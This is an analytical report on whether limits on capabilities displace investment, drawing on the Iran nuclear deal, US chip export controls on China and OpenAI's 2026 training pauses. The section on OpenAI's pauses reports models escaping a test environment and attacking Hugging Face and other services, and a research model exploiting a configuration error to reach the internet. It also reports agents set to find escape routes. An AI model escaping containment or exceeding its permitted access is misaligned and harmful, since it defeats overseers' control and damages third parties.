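Stored machines can explain only part of this change. If Iran had reinstalled everything it had put away and rebuilt its old stock of uranium, its breakout time would have fallen from twelve months to roughly the two to three months it had been before the deal. The further fall to two weeks or less was proportionally similar, with each cutting the time to about a fifth, but it required many more advanced centrifuges than Iran had in 2015 and a stock of much more highly enriched uranium.

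This division is crude and probably overstates the contribution of the stored machines, because newer centrifuges could do some of the work that Iran would otherwise have needed old ones for. Some advanced machines had also been in storage, so the two groups overlap. Still, the second step shows that an inspector who had perfectly monitored every sealed machine would have missed much of Iran's later capacity.

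Counting newly active machines can also mislead. In 2020 Iran began running 174 centrifuges in a new part of its Natanz site. According to Crisis Group, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, explained that output had not risen significantly because the machines had previously been running elsewhere.

The deal probably did not displace effort into research. Iran already had about 1,000 advanced centrifuges installed before 2015, and the deal restricted how many newer ones it could test. The large expansion came after both sides had stopped complying. The research that the deal permitted probably did help Iran expand faster than a country starting from nothing. Iran therefore appears to have accumulated knowledge under the limit, then invested heavily once the limit had broken down.

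Iran also used spare capacity to bargain. In November 2024 it offered to stop enlarging its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. The Institute for Science and International Security judged in its *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024) that Iran could easily reverse this, and that more advanced centrifuges would keep shortening the breakout time. The IAEA's governing board censured Iran anyway. Iran retaliated by activating more centrifuges, as Davenport (2024) reports in *Iran Activates Centrifuges After IAEA Rebuke*, and it could do so quickly because it had idle machines.

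### What the 2025 attacks destroyed

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June, according to the IAEA (2025). Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged all but one of Iran's enrichment plants. The exception is a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but has never let inspectors visit. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says that the highly enriched uranium survived the strikes and that some centrifuges probably did too.

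Before the attacks, International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost every day. The visits stopped when the bombing began, and the agency says it has since lost "continuity of knowledge" of the uranium. In November 2025 Iran declared its Cairo agreement with the agency no longer valid (IAEA, 2026). A second war began in February 2026. By November 2026 the agency still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency had also lost track of about 8,600 kilograms of less enriched material.

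The strikes therefore removed more equipment than the deal did, but inspectors can't find the remaining stock, which they could monitor before. Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence whether its breakout time is now much longer than two weeks. That depends on how many centrifuges survived and whether the Isfahan plant works.

### Whether destruction lasts longer than storage

For equipment, the record mostly fits the expectation that destruction has a longer-lasting effect than storage. Iran brought stored centrifuges back into use within months of abandoning the limits, and the United States could load much of its reserve of warheads within six months. The reactor at Arak had not operated when Israel bombed it in 2025, more than nine years after workers filled its core with concrete.

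Uranium is an exception, because getting rid of it has no lasting effect if its owner keeps the means of making more. Iran shipped most of its enriched stock abroad, which removed it as thoroughly as destroying it would have. But by late 2024, about five years after it began exceeding the limits, Iran had enough enriched uranium for several weapons, because it still had centrifuges and the staff to run them.

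The comparison also overstates the advantage of destroying equipment over storing it, because governments tend to give up what they want least. SALT I let each side add submarine launchers if it dismantled older ones, so the scrapped launchers stayed gone partly because their owners had something better. Iran may likewise have been more willing to give up one unfinished reactor than its centrifuges.

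Knowledge survived every limit. Iranian engineers still know how to build centrifuges, and even after the bombing, the outside world is not confident that they can't rebuild. But knowledge alone was never enough. The United States has known how to make plutonium cores for warheads since 1945, yet Knox reports that it has no hope of meeting the target Congress set in 2015 of making 80 a year by 2030. It has spent billions of dollars on the effort. A country that keeps its experts but loses its factories may need well over a decade to recover.

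The closest AI equivalent to a sealed centrifuge is a chip that its owner has unplugged under inspection, and some proposals go further and call for chips that a government could destroy. In Iran, better centrifuges mattered about as much as the return to the old level. If chip designs and algorithms keep improving during a limit, guarding or destroying the old chips would likewise address only part of the capacity that could return when the limit ends.

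## Chip export controls and stockpiling in China

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. This is the largest real-world test so far of limiting one input to AI development. Chinese firms have bought chips ahead of new rules, invested in domestic production, rented computing power abroad and worked on methods that need less of it. Some of this would have happened anyway, because China has had a policy of building its own chip industry since 2014 and every AI developer wants cheaper training.

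### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the controls. The table's entries up to 2025 are based on the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), and those for 2026 are based on the Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) and the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

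| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips and equipment for making advanced chips |
| October 2023 | BIS also restricts the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule |
| December 2024 | BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips need) and more chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips, but says in May that it will not enforce it |
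| Spring 2025 | Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with the 2023 rule, now needs a licence |
| July–August 2025 | The government allows H20 sales in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access to chips abroad, requires licences for five more countries and formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule |

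Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, twice responded to a new rule by designing a chip that fell just within its limits. The first, the H800, exchanged data with other chips more slowly than the H100 did. When BIS restricted the H800 too, Nvidia offered the H20, which had less processing power but plenty of fast memory, so it suited inference better than training.

The relaxation of January 2026 limited shipments to China to half the number of chips that went to American customers for domestic use. Chips bound for China also had to pass tests in the United States and faced a 25 per cent tariff on the way. In a press release, BIS (2026) argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry.

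By then the Chinese government was limiting imports as well. In August 2025 it told local firms to stop buying Nvidia chips over security concerns, which left the status of some 700,000 promised H20s uncertain, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by 24 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The United States then cleared ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but the firms held off buying after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

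Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter to 25 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. For more than a year, two governments have been restricting the same trade, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the American controls. Firstpost's *Shipments of Nvidia H200 AI chips to China remain stalled* quotes a US official's testimony to Congress confirming that smugglers also bring in an unknown number of chips.

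### Buying before the deadlines

The clearest sign of stockpiling comes from early 2025. Shilov (2025), in *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x*, cites a report that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and other Chinese firms had spent more than $16 billion on H20 chips in the first quarter. Nvidia's sales to China and Hong Kong had averaged about $4.3 billion a quarter over the previous financial year. Shilov thinks the firms were trying to beat the AI Diffusion Rule, which was due to take effect in May. Some of China's AI infrastructure was unused at the time, which fits stockpiling better than an immediate need for chips.

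But the deadline can't explain the whole increase, because the firms were already buying more each quarter. The comparison is also between reported orders and recorded sales, and customers may not have received everything they ordered. If firms were only buying earlier than planned, we would expect sales to fall afterwards. This couldn't be checked, because the licence requirement for the H20 halted sales that spring regardless of whether buyers had stockpiled chips.

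The way the US introduces export controls makes this kind of buying easier. The Congressional Research Service points out that BIS takes time to develop its rules, which may warn firms of what is coming, and that it sometimes allows sales to continue for a period after a rule takes effect. BIS also suspended one rule, which extended restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the government's restricted list, from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Edelman, 2025, *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities*). The published end date gave affected companies a year's notice to buy what they might later need.

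China had also prepared for interruptions before the 2022 controls on AI chips. When its competition regulator approved an acquisition by Nvidia in 2020, it required the company to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its graphics processors. By then, the United States had already begun restricting the Chinese technology company Huawei.

BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024 but continued, with interruptions, to allow sales of the H20, which contains it. A firm stockpiling H20s after that date was therefore also acquiring memory it could no longer buy separately. In August 2025, Chinese officials were reportedly still pressing Washington to relax the memory controls. This suggests that any reserve of memory was too small to make the controls irrelevant, although a buyer with large stocks might also want more.

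Chips bought early lose value as better ones appear, but chipmaking equipment bought early can keep producing chips for years after the supply of equipment stops. American exports of this equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, before the main controls, then fell to $5.1 billion in 2022, $4.4 billion in 2023 and $4.2 billion in 2024. On these figures, the growth up to 2021 reflects China's industrial policy rather than a rush to buy before the controls took effect.

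However, the export figures leave out sales made through other countries, and these sales have become very large. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*, the American equipment makers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA earned about $19 billion from China in their 2025 financial years. Direct shipments from the United States were only about $2 billion in 2025. Much of the rest came from factories in Singapore and Malaysia, where all three companies have expanded.

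China's share of these companies' revenue fell between 2024 and 2025, from 37 to 30 per cent at Applied Materials, from 42 to 34 at Lam and from 43 to 33 at KLA. Chinese factories may have been buying less because they had already stockpiled equipment, but the controls had also closed off more of the market and Chinese competitors were taking customers. Applied Materials' finance chief estimated that the controls covered the equivalent of about a tenth of the Chinese market in the 2024 financial year and more than twice that in 2025. We therefore can't tell from the fall in China's share how much equipment Chinese factories had bought early.

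### Investment in Chinese chips

In 2014, long before the controls, the Chinese government announced a goal of leading the world in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. Only investment beyond what that policy would have produced counts as displacement.

Investment has been growing quickly. Naura, China's broadest equipment supplier, had revenue of 6.05 billion yuan in 2020 and 27.14 billion in just the first nine months of 2025, an annual rate about six times as high. Among other suppliers, AMEC grew by 37 per cent in 2025, and the smaller Piotech nearly doubled its nine-month revenue. These sales measure investment fairly directly, because an equipment maker's revenue is what chip factories spend on its machines.

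Part of the Chinese suppliers' growth came from sales that replaced foreign machines rather than adding to them. Tom's Hardware reports that their profit margins shrank as they undercut one another for business that foreign companies used to have. If a factory buys a machine from Naura instead of Applied Materials, Naura's revenue rises but the factory's total investment may not change.

Chinese AI chip makers have drawn on public and private money. The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports* reports state support for Huawei and Cambricon, and mentions the recent stock-market listings of MetaX and Moore Threads. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the restrictions had cut his company's share of the Chinese market for AI data-centre chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. He was campaigning for permission to sell in China, so he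 had reason to stress how much the controls helped his rivals. But the loss of the dominant supplier very likely increased demand for Chinese chips.

Chinese officials worried that H200 imports would slow the domestic industry, and considered requiring buyers to buy a set proportion of Chinese chips with each order, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that by November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. In July, officials had reportedly told companies that they might receive limited numbers of H200s for training but should prioritize Chinese processors for inference.

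Beijing restricted Nvidia's chips even when Washington was willing to allow their sale, so it might eventually have protected Chinese chipmakers without American controls. But it had tolerated Nvidia's near monopoly until 2022. It seems most likely that China already wanted to protect its chipmakers, and that the controls made it willing to do so sooner by showing that foreign supply could be cut off. If so, the controls have shifted some investment into Chinese AI chips, but much less than the industry's full growth since 2022.

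The equipment controls work in the opposite direction by limiting the machines that Chinese factories can use. The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* gives this as one reason Chinese chips still trail American ones. Together, the chip and equipment controls have thus given Chinese chipmakers more customers while making it harder to supply them. Restricting only finished chips would probably cause more displacement.

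*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patent applications in fields that American technology restrictions covered with those in fields they did not, before and after the restrictions. In the affected fields, applications in China by American applicants fell by 12 to 40 per cent relative to the others. Applications there by Chinese applicants did not fall significantly. The study also describes a spillover that reduced Chinese companies' patent filings abroad, and suggests that these companies had less reason to innovate because their American market was shrinking. That would be the scale effect from the earlier model. However, patent applications are a loose measure of research, and companies may stop filing in countries where they no longer expect to sell.

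### Renting chips abroad

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could often rent one abroad. In October 2023, BIS restricted chip exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. But as the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, the rule did not expressly cover a foreign data centre that kept the chips and sold computing time to Chinese customers. BIS had also advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

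In November 2026, BIS moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to US AI chips abroad. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It applies across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting the work between buildings. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that the rule also covers remote access used to train models for these companies, but exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online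 shops.

Nvidia's likely loss of revenue gives a rough idea of how much computing Chinese firms were renting. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). On that estimate, foreign data centres would be a far larger source of advanced chips for China than licensed H200 sales. But this is one bank's estimate of lost sales, and it may include chips for customers with no connection to China.

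Of the four responses, renting chips abroad is the easiest to attribute to the controls. Chinese firms would still have used some foreign data centres to serve foreign users, but they would have had little reason to rent so many chips in Southeast Asia if they could have installed the same ones at home. The renting probably hasn't increased the total number of chips. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the new rule would not reduce the company's total revenue, because other customers were waiting for its chips. If so, Chinese renters were competing with those customers for a limited supply, and the controls mostly changed where the chips went.

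Rented computing power is also a poor form of latent capacity for the renter. When the contract ends, the chips stay in a Malaysian data centre, and their owner can rent them to someone else. A Chinese developer that has spent its budget on rent rather than hardware may have nothing left after the 90 days except the models it has trained.

### DeepSeek and efficiency

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is the usual example of a developer that responded to a shortage of compute by using it more efficiently. It trained its language model on H800 chips, whose slower connections gave its engineers a particular reason to reduce the data traffic between chips during training. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a January 2025 Brookings Institution article whose argument follows the theory of induced innovation. The article argues that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress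 by forcing engineers to do more with limited compute.

The theory is plausible for methods that deal with slow connections, because few American developers had the same problem. It is less plausible for DeepSeek's other ways of saving computation. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, a model made of many smaller networks that uses only a few of them for each piece of text, so it needs much less computation than a conventional model of the same size. But Google researchers, who had access to all the chips they could afford, had built very large language models this way before October 2022.

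In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) traced the methods behind several open models to the papers that introduced them. Of the 17 methods he found in DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had developed five. Barnett warns that this share is probably too high, since companies tend to cite their own work. Because DeepSeek took most of these methods from researchers elsewhere, its efficiency can't all have come from Chinese engineers adapting to the controls.

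A developer with plenty of chips also gains from more efficient methods, because it can use the compute it saves to train a more capable model. So we should expect that DeepSeek would have looked for efficiency gains even without the controls, though the controls may have changed which ones it pursued first. We can't compare its work before and after the controls began in October 2022, because the company was founded in 2023.

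DeepSeek's success is also an awkward example because Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China for about a year, since the first rule restricted only faster chips. It therefore shows what talented engineers could do with a slightly weakened version of one of the best chips then available, and is weaker evidence of what they could have done if BIS had covered the H800 from the start.

Barnett makes a more modest claim than the Brookings article. He concludes that American controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because researchers developed many of the methods in his catalogue with modest amounts of hardware that those countries already have. This doesn't show that scarcity speeds up progress. Barnett accepts that his evidence comes from a time when leading laboratories had fairly abundant compute, and that a shortage could push researchers towards methods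 that need less of it. His figures also leave out many failed experiments and much of the testing needed to show that a method still helps at full scale, and a firm short of chips might struggle to do that testing.

### How short of compute Chinese firms are

Evidence from late 2026 strongly suggests that the four responses have not made up for the controls and that Chinese firms are still short of compute. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 cards, at a total list price of over $35 billion, according to The Indian Express. The RTX PRO 5500 is a workstation card much less suited to training than the H200, and the buyers mainly wanted it for inference. Nvidia told its partners that they might receive only 5 to 10 per cent of what they had asked for, which would mean about 150,000 to 300,000 cards for these three firms.

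Firms that expect a supplier to ration its product may order more than they need, so the orders overstate demand. But prices suggest a severe shortage. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times its price a year earlier.

In 2025 the server maker H3C publicly warned that Nvidia chips might run short. Tansun Technology, which sells AI computing services, told investors in October 2026 that it had agreed to buy 20,000 RTX PRO 5500 cards, but that shortages and foreign technology controls could delay or reduce deliveries.

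Domestic production is still too small to fill the gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the January 2026 policy would let China buy just under a million H200s. That is more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories were expected to make that year. Expected domestic output was therefore below half a million, so the stock in Hong Kong alone would exceed a year's production of comparable Chinese chips.

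That stock is an unusually clear example of latent capacity, since the chips are finished, close to their intended users, and mainly need an import permit. Its size is somewhat uncertain because the figure comes from two unnamed people. ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA* gives a price of about $27,000 per chip, so 600,000 chips would cost about $16 billion. That is nearly seven times the China sales that Nvidia reported for the quarter to October. Nvidia may have sold some of the chips earlier, or may not yet count the rest as sold.

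Chinese chips are weaker than Nvidia's as well as scarcer. BISI's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* says that Huawei's best chips have 60 to 70 per cent of the H200's capability, and that Huawei can make only hundreds of thousands while Nvidia makes millions. At 65 per cent, 500,000 Huawei chips would have the capability of 325,000 H200s. The percentage is rough, because the article elsewhere suggests that the H200's advantage is much larger. By late 2026 the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's best chips.

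Chinese models seem to be closer to American ones than these hardware figures would lead one to expect. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, put the lag at roughly three to six months, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and Sacks had campaigned for the H200 sales, which a small lag helped to justify. Even if the lag is short, China could still have a large shortage of compute, because its developers can build on published foreign research, rent chips abroad and prioritise training over inference. Matching a known result is also generally easier than achieving it first.

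The shortage is consistent with displacement. Export controls can leave a country with more domestic chips than it would otherwise have had but less compute overall, because the foreign chips it lost were better and more plentiful. This is probably China's position. The controls have increased investment in some substitutes but reduced the total compute available to Chinese firms. Beijing is partly responsible for the reduction, since it could ease the shortage at once by admitting the chips in Hong Kong.

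The controls have not discouraged the large buyers from spending either. ByteDance planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Beijing allowed it, up from about 85 billion in 2025. This supports the first premise of the backfire argument, that the actors still want the capability and keep their budgets. But China's technology companies have large businesses outside AI and are competing with American firms that are still advancing, so their spending is a poor guide to a specialist laboratory's budget during a pause.

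### What applies to a limit on training runs

The export controls restrict chips, so Chinese firms had to develop another supply of hardware or rent it, and after four years they still don't have enough. A firm under a training cap would only need to keep ordering chips from Nvidia. The third premise should therefore be easier to satisfy under a cap, and China's shortage is no evidence that developers would fail to accumulate hardware under one.

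A training cap would also put different pressure on algorithm research than a chip shortage does. Because chips are scarce, Chinese researchers have to limit the computing power they use for testing ideas as well as for training the final model. Under a cap, researchers could run as many permitted experiments as their chips allowed, and a laboratory with a growing stock of chips might have more room to experiment than before. We therefore can't infer from DeepSeek's record how quickly well-supplied laboratories would improve their methods.

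The controls also restrict only China, while its main rival continues. This gives the Chinese government a strategic reason to support domestic chips even when they are worse and more expensive, as the earlier model predicts for an actor in a race. A limit on every country would weaken that motive, provided each believed the others were complying. It would also remove some of the alternatives that have helped China, because nobody could rent chips abroad for a run that was forbidden everywhere, and there would be no published results from beyond the cap to copy.

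People hurry to buy or use whatever is about to be restricted. Under the export controls they stockpiled chips, but before a cap on training they would rush to complete training runs. A laboratory with six months' notice might start its largest run early and finish it before the cap applied. It would then have a more capable model rather than a stock of unused chips, so long notice could defeat part of the cap's purpose without adding any latent capacity.

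Chinese buyers' decisions have also depended on when they expected the controls to end. In 2025 they showed little interest in the RTX 6000D, a card with performance similar to the RTX PRO 5500, partly because they hoped the US government would soon allow better chips. By late 2026 those hopes had faded, Nvidia had discontinued the 6000D, and the card's price in China had doubled. This fits the earlier argument that firms invest less in working around a limit when they expect it to end soon.

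## Whether a training pause lowers spending on chips and data centres

Chinese firms kept buying chips under the export controls because they still had work for them. A laboratory that can't start its next large training run has less work for new chips and may order fewer. If enough laboratories cut their orders, hardware investment would fall during a pause, contrary to the third premise of the backfire argument.

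### The argument from demand

Nvidia designs chips, manufacturers build factories and cloud companies order data centres because they expect AI developers to pay for the results. Some opponents of the overhang argument think a pause would lower those expectations, so these companies would invest less and fewer people would enter the field. A developer needs all of these inputs, so a shortage of any one would slow it after the pause. On this view, a sharp jump in capabilities is likely only if a pause holds back one input while the others keep growing at their old rate.

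Both sides cite the chip shortage of 2023. Chipmakers left customers waiting during a boom, which suggests that they are cautious about adding capacity and would be even more cautious if their largest customers cut back. But a chip factory takes years to build, and a seller with a near monopoly can profit from limiting supply, so the shortage may have had little to do with caution about demand.

If chip supply is the bottleneck, a fall in demand shortens the queue before it reduces production. Suppose factories can make 100 chips a month and customers want 130. A pause that removes 20 orders leaves 110, so the factories still run at full capacity. Chips go unsold only if demand falls by more than 30. The shorter queue could still affect later production, because chipmakers consider future demand when they decide whether to build another factory.

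Critics of the demand argument also expect chip sales to keep growing during a pause, because companies would still buy chips for inference on existing models. Some also see a pause as an opportunity for newcomers. While the leading laboratories can't extend their lead, a rival can buy chips, catch up to the permitted limit and be ready to race when the limit lifts. Those purchases would be real displacement, because without the pause the rival might not have entered a race it expected to lose.

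Investors' behaviour gives the demand argument some support. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, argues that investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase in compute all at once, and would rather fund a smaller step, see what the resulting models earn and then decide about the next one. A long pause would leave them without new models to judge by, although they could still see how much the old ones earned.

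### How much compute a pause would free

How much a pause could reduce demand depends on the share of the world's AI compute used for the work it stops. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier laboratory about 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These are median estimates with wide margins, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

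In 2025 OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for research and training and the rest for inference. The research and training share was higher in 2024, when the company spent $3 billion on training compute, $1 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI's analysis of its spending. Anthropic's split is less precisely known, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) says that research and training took most of its compute spending in 2025.

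Epoch AI finds that final training runs, which produce the finished models, account for a small share of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the rest goes on experiments. The largest runs can still occupy a lot of hardware while they last. OpenAI trained its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on more than 100,000 graphics processors, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If these were Nvidia GB200s, each with the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, the run used the equivalent of about 15 per cent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of the larger fleet it had by 2026.

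Much of the world's AI compute is outside these laboratories. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the working total at the end of 2025 at about 16 million H100 equivalents. Other uses probably include work by smaller developers, image and video generation, and social media recommendations. The table estimates how much compute three kinds of pause would free. It assumes that all five developers divided their compute as OpenAI did. It also assumes that final runs took a fifth of research and training compute, which is a guess.

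| What stops | Share of the world's working AI compute |
|---|---|
| Research and training at OpenAI | 5% |
| Research and training at all five developers | 19% |
| Final training runs at all five developers | 4% |

Epoch AI considers it possible that only 12 million H100 equivalents were working, in which case each share would be a third larger. A pause that covered only final runs would still directly free very little compute. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, and at that rate it grows by 4 per cent in about two weeks.

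These shares probably understate the effect on new orders. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18 per cent of the working stock but, on Epoch AI's figures, accounted for about 22 per cent of what the world added in 2025. Laboratories also run many experiments to prepare for a large run, and some of these would be pointless if the run couldn't go ahead. The reduction from a cap on the largest runs therefore lies between the last two rows, unless laboratories find other uses for the compute.

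### Whether inference would take up the slack

The most obvious other use for the chips is inference. A developer that divides its compute equally between research and inference could switch all its research chips to serving customers and double its inference capacity without buying anything. If its need for inference compute quadruples every year, about the rate at which OpenAI's fleet grew in 2024 and 2025, it would use up the extra capacity in six months. After that it would need as many new chips for inference as it would have without a pause, though still none for research, so the pause would delay its build-up by six months but not end it.

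That calculation depends on customers using models more and more even after the models stop improving. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, seemed to be growing much faster than supply. The price of renting a graphics processor had risen by about 30 per cent that year. Laboratories with spare chips would therefore have easily found customers in the first months of a pause.

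The evidence is less helpful for judging a longer pause, because it all comes from a period when developers kept releasing better models. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, with especially strong demand for coding and for AI agents that carry out tasks. Some of the new customers would have come anyway as more companies learned to use existing models, but others came because new models could do things the old ones couldn't.

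A pause that covered only the leading laboratories could also reduce their revenue by exposing them to more competition. *The Epoch Brief* estimates that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by about four months, so cheaper rivals might catch up within a few months and force prices down. The leading laboratories would then have less to spend on new data centres, though total demand for chips might hold up because somebody would still have to run the cheaper models.

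### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026 look at first like a direct test. The first came after its models broke out of a test environment in July and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately halted some uses of frontier models in its research clusters, where they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.) Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold longer, until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

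The pause was far from total. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Some research resumed within days or weeks, as engineers moved each kind of work into a more secure environment.

The second pause was shorter but broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

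OpenAI has not fully explained how it used the freed chips. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources towards safety. It chose safety and alignment research as the first work to move into the new environments, and during the second pause it set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its own systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and several routes to the internet. OpenAI therefore used some of the compute to make it safe to resume training, so this compute was not idle, and using it this way was not an investment in more hardware.

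The new safeguards also need chips permanently. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring systems use about 20 per cent as much compute as the inference they check. If they checked half of its inference, OpenAI would need about 10 per cent more compute to do the same work. A pause that ends with stricter monitoring could therefore raise demand for chips afterwards, even without stockpiling.

### Spending before and after

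Spending was already rising quickly before the pauses. The largest cloud companies were increasing their capital spending (money for long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) by about 70 per cent a year, and Epoch AI expected the industry's capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. OpenAI's compute bill had grown from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, and Anthropic's from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion. OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026. It forecast internally that it would have data centres with at least 10 gigawatts of power in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025.

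Spending shows no obvious change after the July pauses. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, doubled its shipments of them between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That one quarter's shipments exceeded OpenAI's total compute at the end of 2025. In October, builders began work on a 720-megawatt building in West Virginia for Anthropic and a 461-megawatt one in Michigan for Oracle and OpenAI. Customers had probably ordered the chips and planned the buildings long before July, so this evidence suggests that the pauses didn't disrupt existing plans, but it doesn't show that they led to new ones.

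The pauses were too short to reveal more. OpenAI's 2026 compute budget is about $137 million a day, so 11 days of all its compute cost about $1.5 billion, or 3 per cent of the year's total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet is between 1.25 million and 2.19 million H100 equivalents, a range too wide to detect a 3 per cent change. OpenAI was also renting most of its chips under long contracts, and presumably had to pay for them whether or not it used them.

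Hardware investment also responds slowly for other reasons. Epoch AI's analysis of lead times gives rough figures for expansions of different sizes.

| What the developer needs | Typical compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
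| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

OpenAI likewise says of its own planning that compute requires "commitments made years in advance", in a statement that Briefly's *OpenAI's 2026 'focus' is 'practical adoption'* reproduces. It also says that it keeps its contracts flexible, so a laboratory facing a long pause might be able to cut its commitments sooner than the table implies, leaving its suppliers with the data centres.

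OpenAI also stopped work to fix particular security problems, and presumably expected to resume once it had fixed them. A company in that position has no reason to cancel a data centre due in 2028, or to buy extra chips to make up for two lost weeks. OpenAI's competitors could keep training and were ready to take any chips it gave up. The fact that spending didn't fall is therefore weak evidence against the demand argument, which concerns long pauses across the industry. The rise in spending is equally weak evidence of displacement, because spending was growing at least as fast before the pause.

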